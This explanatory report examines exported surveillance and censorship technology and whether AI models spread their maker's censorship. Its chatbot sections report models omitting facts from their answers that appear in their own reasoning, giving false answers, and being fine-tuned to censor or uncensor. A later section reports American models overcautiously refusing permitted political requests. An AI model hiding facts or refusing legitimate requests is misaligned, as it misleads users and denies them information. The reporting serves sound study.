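| Thales | France | Licensing software on Geedge's servers |
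| Utimaco | Germany | Interception software |
| Datafusion | United Arab Emirates | Monitoring centres where officials consult the intercepted data |

In its early stages, the Chinese system that replaced the Western one ran partly on Sandvine's old hardware and reused Niagara's cable taps. According to Amnesty International, Geedge's machines won't operate without licensing software from the French company Thales, but Thales says Geedge's product doesn't rely on it to function. Both statements may be partly right. Licensing software doesn't inspect traffic, but a seller can use it to stop a product from running once the customer's licence expires.

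The German and Emirati system may be the more intrusive of the two. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan*, a press release about the investigation, it can monitor more than four million people at once. It can read ordinary text messages, but when someone visits an encrypted website, it shows only which site they visited. Court records show that officials never obtained the warrant Pakistani law requires. A Pakistani journalist told Amnesty that after he published a story about corruption, the authorities questioned people he had spoken to, including those he had spoken to on WhatsApp. He now goes months without speaking to his family for fear of drawing attention to them.

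Pakistan was already filtering the web with Canadian technology before the Chinese company Geedge arrived, and it has intercepted phone calls with German software. Chinese technology improved Pakistan's existing censorship. A study of Chinese exports alone would miss this history and count Pakistan as a buyer of the Great Firewall.

### When did Sandvine leave?

The dates don't support Global Voices' report that Sandvine ended its contract with Pakistan under pressure from US sanctions. If sanctions had driven Sandvine out, Washington would have cleared the way for a Chinese competitor. But Amnesty International places Sandvine's exit in 2023, and an internal Geedge document shows the new system at several sites in Pakistan by 8 December that year. The US Commerce Department added Sandvine to its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, only in February 2024,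 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024).

The listing came too late to explain the change of supplier in Pakistan. Fear of sanctions might still have influenced Sandvine in 2023, since its sales to repressive governments had drawn criticism for years.

The US listing did affect what Sandvine sold elsewhere. When Washington took the company off the list in October 2024, Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving another 24. The total of 56 is far more than the five foreign clients in the Geedge leak, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because telecom companies also use Sandvine's products for routine work such as managing congestion. Still, they show that a Western company had been a large supplier of this equipment to undemocratic governments, and that American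 pressure could make it leave.

Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the reforms in *Proceed with caution* but doubted that they would last. Pakistan's experience also suggests that if another seller is ready, a company's departure may cause the government only some expense and a few months of disruption.

### Did the sellers or the buyers start it?

A more powerful China could increase demand for surveillance and censorship systems if Chinese companies and officials create that demand, but if governments want the systems anyway, it would mostly change which suppliers they use.

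China encourages the trade, and its police contracts helped its surveillance companies begin exporting. Tong and Cai found that Geedge had advertised for staff to take postings of three to six months in countries including Pakistan, Malaysia and Algeria. A Chinese state-owned company owns one supplier of servers for Pakistan's second system. Beraja and colleagues had no data on whether Beijing subsidises surveillance exports to autocracies, so hidden support remains possible.

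Chinese companies' staff have sometimes done more than sell equipment. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees in Uganda had helped the security services break into the messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star turned opposition politician. The police then stopped his planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters. The Journal also reported that Huawei employees in Zambia had helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers, whom the police then arrested. Huawei denied the allegations. The Journal found no evidence that the Chinese government or Huawei's executives in China had known about the help, or that the help had relied on special features of Huawei's equipment.

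In both countries, the government had chosen the targets and asked for help. Pakistan's regulator likewise invited bids for a web-monitoring system in 2018, the year Fang founded Geedge. It bought first from a Canadian company, then from China when that company left. The timing of purchases in the trade study also suggests that buyers were responding to their own problems, because Beijing has no obvious reason to promote camera sales harder in years when a foreign government faces protests.

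In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argued for looking at buyers. She found Chinese public security platforms in at least 80 countries, including both democracies and autocracies. She attributed their spread to China's foreign-policy interests, the strength of its companies, and conditions in the buying countries that made the systems attractive despite worries about privacy. A mayor whose city has a high murder rate may sincerely want cameras to catch murderers, and a later government may use them to follow its opponents. Warning such a mayor about Beijing's intentions is unlikely to help unless somebody offers another way to reduce crime.

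Whether a government watches and censors its people seems to depend on what it wants, but the technology it can buy affects how well it does so. Pakistan's first system could block websites, but Amnesty International notes that it didn't work very well at its intended task of searching the web for immoral material by keyword. Its replacement, from the Chinese company Geedge, can detect VPNs and trace a website visit to a particular SIM card. Having a Chinese seller may have mattered even more to Myanmar's junta, which had fewer alternatives because of Western sanctions and bad publicity. Geedge didn't persuade these governments to become censors, but the people living under them are worse off because it exists.

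A successful example could also increase demand. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* argues that the leak shows a growing willingness to adopt China's approach, and that other governments may try to copy the exposed software. Erie and Streinz found a combination of push and pull in data laws, which also describes this trade fairly well. But only a handful of clients are known, and all of them had records of censorship before they bought, so they are weak evidence that the willingness is spreading to new kinds of countries.

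### What would a lead in frontier AI add?

China became the largest exporter of surveillance AI while American companies were ahead in AI generally. Its exporters succeeded with facial recognition that was good enough for their customers. Geedge's gateway depends even less on frontier AI. It matches traffic against rules, relies heavily on free open-source software to store and search data, and runs on ordinary servers. US controls on advanced AI chips would do little to stop a company like Geedge from exporting such a system.

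Better AI could still improve exported surveillance and censorship tools. Engineers now reverse-engineer VPN apps to learn how to detect them, and AI agents could do much of this work within hours of a new release. VPN developers could use similar agents to change how their apps avoid detection. Officials could also ask in plain language who has started using Signal since last week's protest, instead of having to know how to query a database. A small, cheap model could handle the request.

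A lead in AI might matter most for reading encrypted messages. A national firewall can block WhatsApp, but a government that wants to read the messages has to break into somebody's phone. According to the Journal, Uganda's security officials tried for days to get into Wine's messages with spyware and failed, while Huawei's employees got in within two days. A model that was good at hacking could do those employees' work in every client country at once, and the seller with the best such model could offer something its competitors couldn't.

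At the current pace, competitors would match the leader's AI within months, while governments keep surveillance systems for years. Pakistan used its first web-monitoring system for about five years before replacing it. Few governments would choose a supplier for a lead that might vanish before installation was finished. A lead of one or two years would be a better selling point, particularly if the seller could deliver improvements through updates.

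The governments that are already Geedge's clients would be the easiest to reach in this way. Their telecom companies have installed the gateways, and Geedge can already change the software from China. A Chinese laboratory with a better model would already have customers, while an American laboratory with the same model would first have to persuade those governments to replace their equipment. Having systems in place may therefore matter more in this trade than having the best AI.

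Dominance could also change the terms of sale. The known clients so far have been willing buyers, but a dominant China might offer a poor country cheap AI services on condition that its telecom companies install Chinese filtering equipment. A government that didn't want a firewall might accept one to get the services. Nothing in the published findings from the Geedge leak shows China doing this. A government that accepted the equipment could still leave the block list empty, unless China insisted on writing the list too.

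## Do AI models carry their maker's censorship to users abroad?

A chatbot brings its maker's restrictions to anyone who opens it, whereas a national firewall requires a government to install it. For example, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes asking Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order. The answer began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and its hopes for "a shared future for mankind".

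### Where the restrictions come in

Developers and operators can restrict a model's political answers at four points. Restrictions applied at two of these points change the model's weights, so they remain in downloaded copies.

| Where | How it works | Does it remain after a download? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out unwelcome documents, or state media supply much of the text on a subject | Yes |
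| Later training | The developer trains the model on approved answers or rewards it for giving them | Yes |
| Instructions | The operator adds hidden text to each conversation, such as an order to stay positive about China | No, whoever runs the model writes new instructions |
| Filters | Separate software checks questions and answers, and can delete a reply | No, unless the software comes with the model |

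DeepSeek's R1 has restrictions in its weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions on subjects sensitive in China, keeping only those that R1 censored and three American models did not treat as harmful. The collection therefore shows how R1 censors but not how often. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on these questions. It gave a stock answer praising China or repeating the official position 97.3% of the time and openly refused 2.7% of the time, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

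### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), AI services must not produce content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert.

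A national standard in force since November 2025 gives the details. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, shows that it covers every point in the table except hidden instructions:

- Developers must reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and must filter the rest.
- They must treat the safety of a model's answers as a main measure of quality during training. "Safety" includes political content.
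- At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, and the first on the list is incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The test needs at least 2,000 questions.
- Operators must screen what users type. The standard suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates.

DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax helped draft the standard. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are releasing models so quickly.

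A model could pass the test by refusing every political question, so the rules also limit refusals. CEIAS reports that a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. But the companies probably write those questions, so they could leave out harmless ones close to sensitive subjects.

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not stop a Chinese company from offering an unrestricted model abroad. But the company would have to train and maintain a second version, and would risk annoying its government for little commercial gain. The restrictions that users abroad encounter may therefore be mostly a by-product of rules for the home market.

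### Refusing, leaving out and making up

A user who is refused an answer can see the refusal and ask elsewhere, but omissions and false statements are harder to notice, particularly for someone who knows little about the subject. Pan and Xu measured refusals and false answers separately in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each.

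When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of questions, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for American models. BaiChuan refused most often but had one of the lowest rates of inaccuracy among the Chinese models, so ranking models by refusals alone would be misleading.

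One Chinese model's answer about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall and stated that the government managed the internet "in accordance with the law". Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That error may result from a lack of training data rather than deliberate design, because censored text contains little about Liu and a model trained on it may make up details.

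Pan and Xu looked for other explanations. The gap in refusals was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study that came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This suggests that the rules matter, although ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the difference instead. Most of the models date from 2023, and the study can't prove what caused the gap.

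*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, provides better evidence of deliberate omission. It compares R1's written reasoning with its final answers. According to CEIAS's summary, R1 included sensitive facts in its reasoning but reworded them or left them out of its answers. Lack of knowledge can't explain these omissions, since R1 had already written the facts down.

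CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek for false and misleading claims. It used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as American models did. The US commerce secretary used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous", so the government had an interest in the outcome, but the academic studies reached similar conclusions.

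Newer studies find less difference in refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found no statistically clear sign that Chinese models as a group are more likely than American models to single out political requests for refusal, although their refusals responded to China's domestic politics. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), ten of 19 models handled claims critical of China much like other political claims. Chinese models may have become less restrictive, or they may be replacing some refusals with evasive answers.

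### Questions about other countries

CEIAS tested whether the restrictions affect answers unrelated to China. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. Questions about food, geography and education did not trigger the restrictions. But when asked how a country treated its political opposition, Kimi K2.5 replaced much or all of its answer with Chinese government language 69% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so 19% of the time. Whether the country was friendly to China made little difference. This pattern would be expected if training had led the models to treat a subject as dangerous regardless of the country involved.

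Another AI model, Claude, scored the answers, and CEIAS asked each question only once. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various companies' servers, and some of those companies may have added instructions. The results therefore show what an OpenRouter customer might have seen in April 2026, but not how much of the censorship comes from the models' weights.

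Language made a large difference in both this test and CAISI's. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports CAISI's results for DeepSeek V3.1 by language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a Moonshot model from November 2025.

| Test | What it counts | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V3.1 | Answers that repeat misleading CCP claims | 12% | 5% |
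| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | CCP talking points that the answers agree with | 26% | 7% |
| CEIAS, four models | Answers on the ten worst topics in which Chinese official content displaces the subject | 59% | 24% |

The rows aren't comparable because CAISI enlarged its question set between the two tests and CEIAS counted something else. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated very few talking points in Spanish and Arabic. Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese, but refusals depended much more on the model than on the language.

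By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested on about 30 topics, answered questions in English, French and Japanese almost the same way as questions in Mandarin. These tests may have included filters or instructions that CAISI's and CEIAS's did not. If most of the evidence is right, though, this censorship abroad mostly affects Chinese speakers, including emigrants who left China partly to escape it.

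### Taking the censorship out

Anthropic's Jack Clark told Congress in 2025 that AI from authoritarian nations would be "inescapably" imbued with authoritarianism. Perplexity, an American search company, had already tried to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1 model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity gathered 40,000 questions about them. The company then wrote factual answers in the style of R1's reasoning and trained the model on them.

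Perplexity tested the new version, R1 1776, on 1,000 sensitive questions. Its judges found no censored answers, while the original R1 had censored about 85%. The retraining hardly affected R1's other abilities, and its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 81% to 80%. These are the company's own results, but Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions and also found no censorship.

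The retrained model was not always accurate. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer most of the questions, and used two AI models to compare its answers with R1 1776's. One rated the original's answers more factual in 58% of cases, and the other in 62.5%. DeepSeek's model evidently contained a good deal of information that it normally left out of its answers.

Retraining can also fail without the operator noticing. To save memory, companies often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller version of R1 1776. The uncompressed model answered questions on all the China-related topics they examined, but a compressed copy refused questions on ten groups of those topics, including Tiananmen. Retraining may alter the parameters so little that rounding them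 can undo the change. Perplexity was selling access to a compressed version, and had fixed the problem by April 2025.

Researchers have since tried methods that need less computing. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes adjusting the calculations inside one of Alibaba's Qwen models while it runs. When asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, the adjusted model gave a balanced answer rather than anti-Chinese propaganda.

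Adding censorship to a model takes little work. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored some other subjects. Any government with a few engineers could use an open-weight model from any country to make a chatbot that censors criticism of its own ruler.

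Few people may ever use the retrained versions. The download page for Perplexity's *R1 1776* showed 57,030 downloads in a month. The number of users could be far lower, since one developer may download a model repeatedly, or far higher, since a company can serve thousands of people from one copy. Most people who want an uncensored answer about China can more easily ask an American chatbot.

### How many people abroad use Chinese models?

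Chinese models have spread quickly, but the available figures measure different things. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Much of that increase reflects how few people had downloaded them before R1. Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many first-month downloads as R1, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. That means gpt-oss had at least twice as many first-month downloads as R1, so Chinese models aren't the only popular open-weight ones.

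RAND estimated that Chinese chatbots had reached about 13% of worldwide use. That figure covers people who use Chinese companies' own services, where hidden instructions and filters still apply. It leaves out people who use a Chinese model inside another company's product, often without knowing it. Pan and Xu mention one such product, GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that was built on Alibaba's Qwen and raised worries about censorship in 2024.

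Users abroad could encounter the restrictions unexpectedly. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao. CEIAS also cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a sensitive subject such as Tibet. CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have shown that anyone intended this.

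### What American models leave out

Some of Beijing's views also appear in American models' answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in a widely used collection of training data. The researchers asked American models political questions in Chinese and English. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the one in English 88% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o.

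To test the cause, the researchers took a model from Meta that had seen little or no Chinese state media and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles. In nearly 80% of comparisons, the retrained model's answer was more favorable to Beijing than the original's. A state that controls its press can therefore influence foreign models without supplying any AI, because its newspapers make up much of the text available in its language. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested.

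American models can be overcautious too. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. Testers in Australia asked for political criticism of various leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with strict speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers requested about Donald Trump but none of the five about Xi Jinping. Two models, one from Google and one from xAI, did not refuse any requests.

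In many refusals about Thailand's king, a Google model cited laws against insulting the monarchy. Those laws do not apply to Australians writing flyers in Australia, and Thailand has no power over Google's training. There is no evidence that Thailand or China ordered the refusals. The companies probably trained their models to be careful about breaking laws, which made the models cautious even where the laws do not apply.

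Newer American models may be less cautious about China. *InfoOps Bench* found that Claude Opus 5 agreed to 83% of requests involving claims critical of China and 70% of those involving harmless political claims.

The US government has tried to influence the political slant of AI models directly. A 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call the rules for applying it largely reasonable. Companies can mostly comply by disclosing how their models work. The order covers only federal purchases, but an American company, like a Chinese one, may prefer to maintain a single model for everyone, so the order could also affect the model other customers get.

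Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama are more worried about informal pressure. When a reporter asked Trump whether his threats against Mark Zuckerberg had caused Meta to loosen its rules on speech in January 2025, he said "Probably". That case involved social media, but a president could put the same pressure on an AI company. China goes much further and requires its companies to pass a political test before offering a service to the public at home.

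### What could a dominant supplier hide?

A supplier's influence over what people read depends on its share of users and on whether they check its answers. On the ten most sensitive topics in CEIAS's test, Chinese official content displaced 41% of Kimi's answers in English. Suppose that 60% of the people in a country used such a model and the rest used one without restrictions. The share of all answers on those topics that Beijing's version displaced would be

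0.60 × 0.41 ≈ 25%

If half of Kimi's users also asked a second model, about 12% would be left with only Beijing's version. The market share and the amount of checking are invented, but the calculation suggests that a popular model could affect a lot of what people read on a few subjects, and that its influence would shrink quickly if they also used an alternative.

If one state had the best AI models, users abroad could still use others. An older or weaker model is good enough to explain what happened at Tiananmen, so a user could write software with the best model and ask another about politics. To prevent that, the dominant supplier would need the local government to block its rivals.

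People may not bother to switch, however. Someone whose assistant already handles their email, shopping and news has little reason to open a second one, and they can't tell from a censored answer that something is missing. A dominant supplier could also keep its best models on its own servers, where nobody else could retrain them. Its censorship would work best on subjects that users know and care little about. A user in Brazil might never notice a missing fact about Xinjiang, but would soon notice if an assistant refused to discuss corruption in Brazil.

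## Would the outcome differ if a democracy led, or if no state did?

What a dominant state would hide, and from whom, depends on its leaders' aims. Proponents of the claim infer China's aims mostly from how the CCP governs at home, but China scholars disagree about how far those aims extend abroad.

### What does Beijing want?

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and focuses on three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States" (as listed by Pekingnology). It concludes that China is a status quo power that cares mainly about keeping its own regime stable, and that abroad it wants to protect its borders, sovereignty and economic relations. If this is right, a dominant China would have little reason to tell a country like Brazil how to police its citizens.

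But a government with larger ambitions might also deny having them. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* suggests that Beijing presents itself as a predictable, status quo power partly to divide the United States from its allies. Party texts don't settle the question of Beijing's aims either. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, read many of them for his 2021 book *The Long Game* and found a long-running strategy to displace the American-led order.

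Doshi and four other scholars replied to the article by Kang and his co-authors in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*. One of them, Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"*, welcomed the article as "a much-needed challenge" to the consensus. The objection that seems most relevant to AI, published by ChinaMed (2026), a research project on China and the Mediterranean, is that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it has taken more risks as it has grown stronger, as its clashes with its neighbours show. A dominant China would be far stronger than any China that scholars have observed.

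China's behaviour towards Australia gives some idea of what China asks for when it has leverage. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. The Chinese embassy then gave journalists a list of 14 grievances, including hostile reporting on China by Australian media and public funding for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. China wanted Australia to say less about China, but did not ask it to censor anything else. Australia kept its free press and its ban on Huawei, and by the end of 2024 China had lifted nearly all the restrictions.

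Beijing goes further with its own exiles. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, counted 1,219 incidents between 2014 and 2024 in which governments physically attacked, detained or deported critics abroad, or had another country do it. China was responsible for 272 of them, more than any other government.

China also tries to influence international institutions. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* (2025) describes an effort to insert CCP principles into their documents and place Chinese officials in leading positions. Such influence could weaken criticism of any repressive government, but it doesn't oblige a free country to change its laws.

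Most of this behaviour is consistent with a government that wants to protect its own rule. But that aim isn't limited to China's territory, because a podcast by an exile in Toronto may worry the party as much as a leaflet in Chengdu. Until now, China has had to choose which foreign critics to pursue. AI makes it easier to watch all of them, so a dominant China could do much more abroad without changing its aims. The most likely result would be close surveillance of Chinese people overseas and pressure on everyone else about a few subjects.

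Exporting the whole Chinese system would be harder. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) calls it "fanciful" to think other countries could replicate the Chinese model, because it depends on an unusually capable bureaucracy with very old roots. He is writing about economic development, but the point applies to policing too.

### Whom do American checks protect?

An American president who wanted to impose censorship on the world would face obstacles that a Chinese leader would not. Courts could block orders, Congress could refuse funding, journalists could publish leaks, and voters could elect somebody else. American companies can also publicly criticise their government and sue it.

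The US government has recently punished foreigners both for allegedly promoting censorship and for their own speech. In December 2025 it barred the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. In July 2025 it imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, who had accused American and other companies of profiting from genocide in Gaza. Such sanctions can cut a person off from banks and online services far outside the United States. Like the Chinese government, the US government will punish foreigners for what they say on some subjects, though it tolerates vastly more criticism at home than China does.

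American legal protections are also much weaker for foreigners. The limits introduced after the 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency mostly protected Americans. The law behind the PRISM programme did not require a separate warrant for each foreigner abroad, and the US government counted 268,590 foreign targets under it in 2023, up from 89,138 in 2013.

Europeans won some protection from American surveillance through their own courts. In 2015 and again in 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. American companies needed that data to do business in Europe, so in 2022 the US government created a special court to hear Europeans' complaints. A dominant United States would have less reason to make such concessions, because customers would have no alternative to its companies.

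Democracies can also build systems that lend themselves to repression. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including licence-plate cameras made by the American company Flock Safety, British police vans with facial recognition, and the platform Chinese police use in Xinjiang. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies alike had features that enable authoritarian practices, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to vary significantly by type of government. They also found that a fragmented system can escape oversight because each participant is responsible for only a small part.

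They deliberately left scale and impact out of their comparison, so it can't show that American surveillance does as much harm as Chinese surveillance. Other evidence suggests a large difference. In Freedom House's 2025 ratings of internet freedom, the United States scored 73 out of 100 and China scored 9.

### What American companies sold to Chinese police

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that American companies had played a large part in designing and building China's surveillance system. It based this on leaked emails, corporate and government documents, and procurement records. AP found that IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor in 2009 to design a national policing system. A Chinese company that had once sold IBM's police software later developed the platform that flagged people in Xinjiang for detention. In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition"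 in China.

IBM said it had cut ties with the Xinjiang contractor in 2014, and the companies generally said they had obeyed the law. They may well have, in which case American law was not enough to prevent such sales. After the Tiananmen massacre, Congress stopped exports of police equipment such as handcuffs and fingerprint devices to China, but the restrictions did not cover much of the computing technology that Chinese police later bought.

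A free press eventually exposed the sales, and some companies had already withdrawn, but by then the technology was in place. The AP's findings fit the trade study, which found no tilt towards democracies in American exports of surveillance AI. If the United States became dominant without tightening its rules, its companies could enable a great deal of repression that their government had never asked for.

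### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to make the AI company Anthropic drop limits on using its model, Claude, for surveillance. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and had loosened its usual terms for national security work. According to the court record summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

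In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The term "lawful" covers more surveillance than it might seem to. American agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A capable model could combine such data into a file on every citizen, and much of this might be legal because Congress wrote the laws before it was possible.

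The Pentagon's argument also has force. Voters elect a government, not a software company, to decide how the country defends itself, and a military can't rely on a tool that its maker might alter or restrict in a crisis. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that fear as reasonable in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided 2–1 on 25 September. In August, a judge in San Francisco had ruled the other way on a separate designation, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

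On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse points out that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

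Anthropic refused its government in public and then won a case in court, which a Chinese company could hardly have done. But Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over the refusal, and other companies will have noticed. A government that loses one supplier can turn to another, or run an open-weight model. Anthropic's contract also protected only Americans from mass surveillance, not people in other countries.

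### Could American leaders escape the checks?

For a dominant democracy to be safer, it has to remain a democracy for as long as it dominates. Suppose that its institutions had a 2% chance of breaking down each year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one breakdown would be

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The 2% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a lasting lead is riskier than a temporary one, even if a good government holds it at first, because whoever took power later would inherit the lead.

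AI could also raise the yearly risk. In its work on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argues that leaders could use AI systems loyal to one person to replace many of the officials and soldiers who might refuse unlawful orders. The courts, Congress and the press would also find it harder to monitor a president whose agencies used far better AI than they did.

American institutions are already under strain. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) put the United States among the three free countries with the largest declines in 2025 and pointed to a dysfunctional legislature and a dominant executive. In the autumn, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one aspect of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as a serious concern. Hendrix and Jahangir's *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (2026) lists federal surveillance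 of online activists and the prosecution of journalists who covered protests in Minnesota among the reasons for the country's internet freedom score.

These declines started from a high level, and American courts still rule against the government. American dominance therefore looks considerably less likely than Chinese dominance to bring deliberate worldwide censorship. The difference is smaller for surveillance of foreigners, which the United States has carried out on a huge scale while its democracy was working normally.

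### What if nobody dominates?

If AI capabilities keep spreading, no state may be able to dictate to the others. But the same spread gives more governments and companies the means to build surveillance tools. Suppose that each supplier has a 30% chance of being willing to serve a particular government, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n suppliers will do so is

1 − 0.7^n

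| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one will serve the government |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 10 | 97% |

The rise from 30% to 97% helps a democracy that a dominant supplier is trying to bully, because the democracy can refuse and buy elsewhere. But it also helps a dictatorship that several suppliers have turned away to find another, which is terrible for its citizens. Evidence that AI spreads quickly therefore weakens the case that censorship and surveillance would spread through coercion, but it can strengthen the case that they would spread through supply. It can also strengthen the case for imitation, because a government can copy a practice only if it can get the tools.

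### Sixteen years of decline

No state has dominated AI so far, and the internet has become less free anyway. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that global internet freedom declined for the 16th consecutive year. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and improved in eight, according to VPNLab's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026). Only 9.1% of internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free.

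The trend is probably real, but the newest figures are weaker evidence than the older ones. Freedom House lost much of its US government funding, cut its coverage from 72 countries to 38 and now consults outside experts on only some of them. Its current funders include Google, which has an interest in internet regulation. The ratings also depend on judgement, although Freedom House asks the same 21 questions about every country.

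AI had little to do with many of the worst events. A Freedom House researcher told Hendrix (2026), in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, that Iran's score fell furthest after its government cut most of the population off from the internet for 88 days. VPNLab reports that by May, Iranian providers were selling access to the global internet at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance.

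Governments seem to have tightened control mainly because they felt threatened. Freedom House's *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies* (2025) found that the governments of the five countries with the steepest falls over 15 years (Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela) had all done so in response to challenges to their rule. Bangladesh, which overthrew its prime minister in 2024, improved the most in both of the latest reports. This supports the view that a government's aims matter more than which country sells it technology.

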